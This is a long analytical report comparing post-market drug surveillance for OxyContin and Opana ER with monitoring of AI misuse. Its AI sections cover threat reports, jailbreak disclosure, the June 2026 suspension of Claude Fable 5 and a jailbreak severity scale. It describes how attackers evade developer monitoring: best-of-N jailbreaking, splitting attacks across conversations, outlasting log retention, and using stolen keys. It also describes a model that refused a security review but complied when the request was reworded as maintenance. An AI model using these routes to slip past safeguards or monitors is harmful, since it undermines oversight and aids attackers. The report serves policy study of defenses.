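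Anyone studying OxyContin faces this problem, because prescriptions for abuse-deterrent opioids, most of them for OxyContin, fell by about a fifth between 2013 and 2017. McNaughton and colleagues handled a similar problem by counting OxyContin posts per 1,000 forum posts, so that they would not mistake a drop in forum activity for a drop in interest in the drug.

Reported abuse per prescription can change even when a tablet is as easy to crush as before. It will fall if doctors stop prescribing the tablet to patients they consider risky, and it can rise if news coverage prompts doctors to report cases they would once have ignored.

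### Why the answer on OxyContin took ten years

Pink Sheet's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reported that the FDA's outside advisers had repeatedly asked for real-world evidence on the new OxyContin. At that point, Purdue had submitted two studies and the FDA was waiting for two more. The advisers finally reviewed the results in September 2020, and most were not persuaded that overdoses had fallen.

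The delay arose partly because the FDA approved the tablet before agreeing on how to study it. The work was also slow. Janoff, Perrin and colleagues published the plan for one of the overdose studies that the FDA required and Purdue funded in *Protocol* in May 2016, nearly six years after the new tablet went on sale. The study was to cover about 7.5 million members of two West Coast health plans from 2003 to 2013.

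The researchers had to find overdoses in medical records by their diagnosis codes, match them to pharmacy records, and add deaths from three states' registries. Because codes are often wrong or vague, staff also had to read patients' charts to check whether an opioid was involved, whether the overdose was deliberate, and what else the person had taken.

Even then, the records could easily link an overdose to the wrong drug. If a patient had active prescriptions for OxyContin and a weaker opioid, the main analysis counted the overdose under OxyContin, whichever drug caused it. A teenager who took a grandparent's OxyContin would appear as having no opioid prescription, which the researchers treated as a sign of illicit use. The chart might include the tablet's name and source, but only if someone had told the doctor.

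Overdoses are also rare, so researchers have to wait for enough of them to accumulate. If a health plan recorded 100 OxyContin overdoses in the two years before the change and 80 in the two years after, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers would need roughly 200 before and 160 after for the same 20 percent fall to be statistically significant. Splitting the cases by drug, cause and route of abuse leaves even fewer in each group.

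### The 2025 review of long-term opioid use

An even more basic question is how often patients who take opioids long-term for chronic pain come to harm. The FDA required manufacturers to study this, and a consortium of them presented two large studies to the agency's advisers on May 5, 2025. The data were already five to six years old, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025).

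One study used medical and insurance records to count overdoses. About 4 percent of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, overdosed within five years, a rate one adviser considered notably high. Commercially insured patients had significantly lower rates of overdose death, perhaps because they had fewer other risk factors and saw their doctors more regularly.

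The true risk for the Medicaid patients may be higher than 4 percent. A patient who becomes addicted is more likely to lose insurance, and the study has no record of overdoses that happen afterward. It also counted only each patient's first overdose. However, the Medicaid patients came from Tennessee, and an adviser warned that the rate might not apply to other states.

The second study interviewed patients to measure misuse, abuse and addiction. The advisers praised its design, but the participants were mostly white, older and English-speaking. Patients could also enroll only after using opioids for some time, so the study missed anyone who died of an overdose before then. The advisers disagreed about how to define addiction. The researchers used both the standard definition and one adjusted for pain, and some advisers thought the adjusted version excluded real problems because they arose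 from treatment.

Most advisers concluded that the two studies confirmed known risks, such as the greater danger of higher doses, but added little new. A couple said the lack of evidence on whether opioids still relieve pain after long use remained a key issue. That July, the FDA added warnings about long-term use to opioid labels. It now had better estimates of the harm but still little evidence of the benefit to weigh against it.

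### What an AI developer can see

A drug company cannot see how a tablet is used after a pharmacy sells it. But an AI developer receives every prompt sent to a model it hosts and produces every answer, so it can search for misuse directly instead of waiting for someone to be hurt.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1 percent chance of working, 300 of them have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Each failed attempt looks like an ordinary refusal on its own, but the attack is hard to miss when the attempts are viewed together.

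An attacker can also split a project into pieces that look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

A developer can find such patterns only if it keeps the conversations for a while. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, Anthropic discarded many business customers' prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days.

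By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an attacker spreads requests over more than 30 days and none of the early ones is flagged, those could therefore be deleted before the later ones arrive.

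### The privacy cost of keeping data

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to limit who may hold or read their clients' information. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many of them could not use the new models under the 30-day rule, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use.

In August Anthropic wrote that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but that it was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. On August 19 OpenAI announced that it was testing a system meant to work without such a rule. According to Axios, the system looks for patterns across a customer's conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, not the conversations themselves.

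About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still analyzes the data, but the alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm must now staff that alert queue itself.

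Alerting the customer should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It should work less well if the customer is the one misusing the model, since the alert would go to the suspect. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's enforcement systems and the classifiers that screen requests in real time still apply to all traffic, which would include that customer's.

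The transition is harder to defend. Anthropic began offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 before the new system was ready, and it extended the offer to Fable 5.2 in November. For those customers, it has temporarily given up the stored data it called essential in August. The customers are probably reputable companies, but Anthropic's investigations show that criminals steal access keys from such companies.

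### What developers' threat reports show

Developers publish accounts of some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

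Attackers can also use stolen access keys to hide from a developer that sees every request. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. In a separate campaign, a political hacker used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

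OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company said at the time that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. By May 2026, Google had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed was developed with AI. Google may have stopped the attack before it began.

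Google has an advantage in connecting misuse to harm because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates computer break-ins for victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's work and data from Google's Gemini models. Other developers depend more on tips. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it began investigating a Cambodian scam operation's use of ChatGPT only after receiving a lead from WhatsApp.

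The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

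Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

### What the threat reports leave out

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are growing more dangerous, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 400 low-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers were active in each half of the year, and that Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk attackers each time. If it caught 100 of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 250 in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33 to 56 percent even though the attackers had not changed.

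The researchers studied only 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail to classify, which adds to the uncertainty. The users' behavior shifted toward work inside victims' networks, which supports the paper's conclusion, but a change in which users Anthropic caught could also have produced that shift.

A count of bans is as hard to interpret as a count of poison-center calls:

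accounts banned = number of users × share who misuse the model × share of them the developer catches

If bans double, the cause may be more users, more misuse or better detection. The developer knows how many users it has but doesn't publish the number beside the cases, so outsiders can't calculate even the rate of detected misuse. Nobody knows what share of misuse developers catch. A developer could estimate it by having testers misuse the model without telling the monitoring team, then counting how many of the testers the team finds.

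Another limitation of case studies is that they show what some attackers can do but not how often they do it. A doctor's report of an unusual overdose has the same limitation. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and that they "aren't typical misuse".

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in those cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may be the reason, since the company says they greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of the nine months covered. Attackers may also have preferred older Claude models with weaker safeguards, or used the new ones without getting caught.

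A developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers sometimes use different companies' models at different stages, so each company might see a few ordinary requests. The pharmacies that supply sodium oxybate address a similar problem by checking one another's records before they ship the drug. AI developers have no similar routine check before they answer a request.

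### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders often find jailbreaks that the developer missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Some developers encourage this with bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that these programs work badly. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

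They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

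Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI offers an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

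Companies that accept jailbreak reports judge the severity themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor, because a serious one embarrasses them. The fentanyl manufacturers had a similar conflict of interest when they assessed their own safety program.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a universal jailbreak before the developer can block it would help every reader with bad intentions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let developers keep the exact prompts and harmful answers confidential. But they would allow researchers to warn governments and other affected companies, and to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. That would protect the public about as well as a permanent ban on discussion and would make it harder for a company to hide a slow repair.

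Anthropic already does something close to this for cybersecurity. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a program that lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, although it doesn't pay for reports. It also published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for biological and other weapons, where the possible harm is at least as great.

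They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. They model it on CERT/CC, an American center that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to take part.

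The FDA's central database of drug side effects, though incomplete, let outside researchers question isotretinoin's program without asking the manufacturers for data. Researchers don't yet have a comparable database for jailbreaks.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that organizations in several sectors were describing attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in and were originally built for authorized testing. The NCSC said the most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission.

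The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The speed, persistence and cost of the attacks did change. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The warning came much faster than the evidence on OxyContin, but it is much less precise. In Martin's account, the NCSC gave no count of attacks. Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The change may reflect a real surge, reports that took weeks to arrive, or both. Current frameworks are also easy to detect, so victims may be noticing a larger share of attacks than before.

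The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", rather than to the powerful models that developers released around September. The resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models. No developer monitors an open model running on an attacker's computer, and requests through a reseller may reach the developer under a stolen key, mixed with other people's.

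A victim usually sees only the attack on its network, which may look the same whichever model the attacker used. Sometimes even the attacker is wrong about which model it was. Anthropic found one reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another company's model. Investigators would probably need the attacker's computer or the developer's logs to identify the model, and Anthropic normally deletes its logs after 30 days.

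## When has a product been pulled back after release?

In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid tablet that Endo had redesigned to resist crushing. The FDA had fairly strong evidence, but it acted almost five years after a Tennessee doctor reported the first cases of a blood disorder among people who injected the drug. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on weak evidence, three days after its launch, when nobody had reported harm.

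### Opana ER's new tablet

Opana ER contains oxymorphone, an opioid about ten times as potent as morphine when injected. People who swallow it absorb only about 10 percent of the drug, so anyone who wants a strong effect has a reason to snort or inject it. Anecdotal reports of people injecting an older oxymorphone tablet go back to the 1960s, according to an FDA staff presentation, *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017).

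The FDA approved the redesigned tablet in December 2011, and Endo replaced the original with it early the next year. The new version contains polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes the tablet hard and turns it into a gel in water. The FDA did not let Endo claim on the label that the tablet deterred abuse.

Endo's trial with people who snorted opioids recreationally looked promising. On the 100-point liking scale, 38 users gave the tampered new tablet an average peak rating of 70, against 88 for plain oxymorphone powder. By the FDA's formula, that is a 46 percent reduction in liking. The new OxyContin, which got a deterrent label, had a reduction of only 23 percent against oxycodone powder, though the drug and dose were different. But a trial of this kind measures only how much people like snorting a drug, not what they will do if they stop.

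In August 2012 Endo asked the FDA to rule that it had withdrawn the original tablet for safety reasons, which would have kept crushable generic copies off the market. GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics* reports that Opana ER brought in $384 million in 2011 and that Endo expected generics to cost it up to $120 million in 2013. Endo cited its own data, in which people abused the new tablet 79 percent less than the generic versions.

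In May 2013, the FDA refused to find that the original Opana ER had been discontinued for safety reasons. Karst (2013) quotes its reasons in *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons*. People could still release the whole dose at once by cutting, grinding or chewing the new tablet, and could still prepare it for snorting with common tools. The FDA also wrote that "certain data suggest" the new tablet was easier to prepare for injection than the old one. It also rejected Endo's second request for a deterrent label because the data were insufficient.

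These refusals stopped Endo from advertising the tablet as a deterrent, but the tablet stayed on sale. By then the FDA had good reason to suspect that the design made injection easier, but it took four more years to act.

### From snorting to injecting

The slides published with Fields's presentation compare how people abused Opana ER before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
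| Poison-center calls about abuse that involved snorting or inhaling | 34 percent | 21 percent |
| Poison-center calls about abuse that involved injecting | 7 percent | 29 percent |
| People entering treatment who had recently abused Opana ER and said they injected it | 17 percent | 38 percent |
| All people entering treatment who had recently injected Opana ER | 0.8 percent | 1.5 percent |

Calls about injecting Opana ER rose from about 10 a year to 18, while calls about snorting it fell from 49 a year to 13. The drop in snorting therefore doesn't fully explain why injecting made up a larger share of calls. Doctors were prescribing less Opana ER by then, so calls about injecting rose even more in proportion to the supply.

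FDA staff found "compelling" evidence that the new Opana ER tablet had moved people who abused the drug from snorting to injecting. They saw no similar shift in poison-center calls after Purdue changed OxyContin. They were less sure that the new Opana ER tablet had increased injecting overall. Injection of Opana ER had begun to rise before 2012, and Tennessee accounted for much of the increase. In one study, people injected crushable generic oxymorphone at a similar rate per tablet dispensed, so some of the injecting would probably have happened without the new tablet.

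### The blood disorder in Tennessee

On August 13, 2012, six months after the new tablet reached the market, a kidney specialist told Tennessee's health department about three unexplained cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP). In this disorder, clots form in the smallest blood vessels, use up platelets and damage red blood cells. It normally affects about one person in 100,000 each year and is often fatal without treatment.

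By the end of October, the state had found 15 people with a TTP-like illness, all of whom survived. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013) compared them with 28 people at a methadone clinic who had also injected drugs recently. Fourteen of the 15 patients had injected the new Opana ER, against 8 of the 28 others. The odds were 14 to 1 among the patients and 8 to 20 in the comparison group, which gives an odds ratio of 35 (14 ÷ 0.4). With so few people, the plausible range was wide, from about 4 to 312, but even an odds ratio of about 4 is a strong association.

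FDA scientists later injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients and no opioid. The animals' red blood cells broke down and their kidneys were damaged, more so at higher doses. The scientists traced most of the effect to polyethylene oxide, which Endo had added to deter abuse and which was harming the people who injected it.

The warnings came fairly quickly. Tennessee alerted other health officials on August 23, the FDA issued a public statement on October 11, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned doctors on October 26. The FDA had received 29 reports of such illness by March 2013 and, despite the warnings, received 30 more by June 2016, including one death.

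### The HIV outbreak in Indiana

Scott County in rural Indiana normally recorded fewer than five new HIV infections a year. In January 2015, state investigators began tracing a cluster of 11. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that by April 21 investigators had found 135 infected people in a community of 4,200. More than four-fifths also had hepatitis C. The state declared a public health emergency and allowed a syringe exchange for the first time.

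The Indiana HIV outbreak had reached 181 cases by November 2015. Of those infected, 159 (88 percent) said they had injected extended-release oxymorphone in the previous year, according to MDedge's *Indiana HIV outbreak linked to injection use of oxymorphone*.

The CDC's accounts conflict on which tablets people were injecting. Conrad and colleagues wrote early in the outbreak that most were 40 milligram tablets with no crush resistance, which would make them the old version or a generic. But Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, describes interviews and group discussions with 56 local people who injected drugs, nearly all of whom used Opana ER. They described a tablet as hard as plastic that turned to gel in water, and interviewers had photographs to help anyone who was unsure. The later account is more detailed and convincing, although both kinds of tablet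 may have been circulating.

### How a harder tablet did more damage

Several people told the CDC's interviewers that they would rather have snorted the drug. One said the new design "pretty much forced me to have to inject". People who could no longer snort OxyContin could swallow it instead, and many did. But swallowing oxymorphone wasted about nine-tenths of the drug, so injecting was the obvious alternative.

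The gel then made each injection session more dangerous. A dose needed too much liquid to fit in one syringe, so people injected two to four times per session. Because the effect wore off within hours and withdrawal was severe, they did this three to seven times a day, which works out to 6 to 28 injections. A whole tablet cost as much as $200 on the street, so two to four people often pooled their money for a quarter of one and shared equipment. A man who later tested positive for HIV told reporters he had injected up to five times a day and often shared needles, according to GBH (2016).

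The displacement formula, in which harm changes by (s × r) − 1, shows how this can outweigh the benefit. Here s is the share of people deterred from snorting who begin to inject, and r is the danger of injecting relative to snorting. If injecting is ten times as dangerous, total harm rises once more than one in ten of those deterred begin to inject. Opana ER's design probably increased both numbers. It led a larger share of people to inject, and it made injecting more dangerous by requiring more injections per dose and adding a toxic ingredient.

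The formula also leaves out contagion. An overdose mainly harms the person who takes the drug, but HIV spreads to others. In Peters's *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana, 2014–2015*, a contact's risk of infection nearly doubled with each additional time an infected person named them as a syringe-sharing partner. More injections among people who already share equipment can therefore turn a few infections into an outbreak.

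The drug-liking trial correctly predicted that people would snort less Opana ER, but it could not have detected the danger, which came from people injecting the drug instead.

### The removal of Opana ER

In January 2016, a year after the outbreak came to light, Endo again asked for a deterrent label, this time claiming only that the drug deterred snorting. The FDA was worried about the shift to injection and planned a meeting of its outside advisers. Endo withdrew the request in August, and the FDA canceled the meeting. The advisers did not meet until March 2017.

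The FDA advisory committees voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks, as Scott reports in *FDA Advisory Committees Want Restrictions on Oxymorphone Hydrochloride ER* (2017). Some members wanted the drug off the market, while others thought a strict REMS would be enough, according to Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS*.

On June 8, 2017, the FDA asked Endo to take its opioid tablet Opana ER off the market and said it would begin formal proceedings if the company refused. The agency had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from the market because of the public health effects of abuse (FDA, 2017). The tablet had earned Endo nearly $159 million the year before (Silverman, 2017). Endo agreed to the request on July 6 (Brennan, 2017). It stopped production at once and planned to ship nothing after September 1 (Pink Sheet,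 *Opana ER*).

The FDA's request covered only the version with the deterrent. Crushable generic copies of the original were still on sale when the advisers met, because the FDA had refused to bar them in 2013. In one of the studies the advisers saw, people snorted these generics more, per tablet dispensed, than any other opioid. Removing the new tablet ended the harm from polyethylene oxide in Opana ER, but it may not have reduced injecting overall, because users could switch to the generics or to heroin.

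### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to stop the public from using its hacking skills. People soon reported possible jailbreaks. Anthropic replied that these had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that didn't depend on the model's special abilities. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

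Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They gave the model software with known flaws. It refused to review the software for security problems but agreed to repair it when the researchers worded the request as ordinary maintenance. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

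Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models, not only Anthropic's.

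The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic was given 90 minutes and no earlier warning. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

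### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters (2026). Officials also maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address officials' concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

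Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" for such a reason. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop all new model releases, because no safeguard in the industry stops every jailbreak. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process based on technical facts.

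The bypass was probably not the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The administration had approved 111 organizations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

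If the real problem was distrust of Anthropic's customer list, a better classifier could not have solved it. The two sides would have needed to discuss who had access to Mythos, and Fable 5 could have stayed on sale in the meantime.

### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic defended itself mainly by arguing that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, since weaker models had matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report. Even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one demonstration exploit.

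Anthropic also asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to review Amazon's report. She runs a security company and has advised the government. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she concluded the model had done exactly what defenders need. She thought the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that several other models could review code in much the same way and that the order took a valuable tool from defenders.

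These arguments show that Amazon's examples were harmless, but they don't show that the bypass itself was harmless. The researchers used software with known flaws, which weaker models could also find. An attacker would be more interested in flaws that only a model like Fable 5 could find. To learn whether the bypass exposed that ability, testers would have to try it on difficult flaws that other models miss. Anthropic said the technique had revealed no such abilities, but it did not publicly describe such a test. The government published no evidence that the bypass could do more than Amazon had shown.

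Both sides of the dispute were open to criticism. In April Anthropic had called this class of model too dangerous for general release, and then it launched one whose safeguards failed within days against a reworded request. Officials could reasonably ask what else would get through. But according to press accounts, they demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Critics also objected to the use of export controls. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that such controls work only where officials can track physical goods, whereas anyone with an email address can reach a cloud model.

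### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier to detect the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the answers in the rest aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

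On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and an attacker can look for another way to word the request. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, a drawback that Moussouris had predicted and Anthropic acknowledged. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the repair made the model less helpful to honest programmers while barely hindering attackers.

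### The two withdrawals compared

| | Opana ER | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on sale before the government acted | More than five years | Three days |
| Main evidence | Surveys, poison-center calls and two outbreaks | One report of a bypass |
| Known harm | 59 reported cases of blood disorder; a link to an outbreak of 181 HIV infections | None reported |
| Public review beforehand | Two-day meeting and a vote | None |
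| Result | Left the market permanently | Returned in under three weeks |

A regulator that waits for proof of harm will act too late for some people, as the FDA did. The FDA could have convened its advisers in 2013, when it had the Tennessee cases and its own finding about injection, but it waited until after an HIV outbreak. Many other long-acting opioids were available, so the usual defense of delay, that patients need the drug, was weak in this case.

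A government that acts before any harm occurs needs another way to judge the danger. Speed matters with AI because a serious jailbreak can spread in hours. A suspension is also easier to reverse than the removal of a drug, so a short one may be reasonable while experts check a report. But the main question about Fable 5 was whether other models could do the same things, and testers could probably have answered it in a few days. Anthropic had a partial answer on the day of the order. The suspension lasted much longer because the two sides had no agreed test of how serious a jailbreak was or when the model could return.

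### A scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted after the suspension was meant to supply such a test. In the draft, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the results:

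- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
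- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but not lower it.

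Anthropic applies the scale to Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw that every scanner now detects. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The scorer would then have added points for breadth, ease and discoverability, and given the jailbreak a serious rating.

If the same jailbreak led a model to the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0.

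The FDA used similar reasoning about the original OxyContin tablet, which became unacceptable when a safer alternative appeared. New alternatives have the opposite effect on a jailbreak, which becomes less serious when attackers have equally good options. In both cases, an old judgment can go out of date. A jailbreak's score can also rise, for instance if a secret technique leaks, so someone has to keep checking it.

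### What would the scale have said in June?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would have scored CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. Officials who believed it exposed Fable 5's special skills would have credited it with some capability gain, and then the other three measures would have counted too. The technique worked on several flaws, took almost no skill and was easy to discover, and the press described it within days. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore have changed the final level a lot.

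The scale would still have helped, because both sides could have used it to focus on the same question and work out how to answer it. Testers could have used the bypass to have Fable 5 look for a set of difficult flaws, then tested other models on the same set. If only Fable 5 found them, the government's concern would have been justified, but if the others found them too, there would have been little reason to keep the model off the market.

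The result would also have depended on who did the scoring. Anthropic's draft names no independent scorer, so developers would still have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as minor. The rule against lowering a score gives little protection if the developer also sets the first one. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as an outside reviewer didn't settle the dispute. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have made the dispute worse. Her judgment that the bypass couldn't be fixed might also have counted against Anthropic, because the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level. Both sides would have been more likely to accept a score from a body they had agreed on before the dispute began.

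The scale also measures only what a jailbreak gives attackers, not how much the repair harms honest users or whether a safeguard pushes people toward something more dangerous. Opana ER's deterrent would have looked like a partial success on a scale like this, because it did make the tablet harder to snort.

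## Who can enforce the conditions of a release?

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it has seen the evidence, order more studies later, fine the company and withdraw the drug. By December 2026 the European Commission had some similar powers over AI models, but developers didn't need its permission to launch one. The US government had almost no written powers of this kind, yet in June 2026 it forced one leading model off the market and got another developer to delay a public launch.

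### What the FDA can order

Congress gave the FDA many of its powers over drugs already on sale in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Before then, the agency had the most influence over a company just before it approved a drug. Afterward its main threat was to withdraw the drug, which was too drastic a response to a late study. The 2007 law added several lesser steps:

- The FDA can require a REMS when it approves a drug, or later if it has new safety information.
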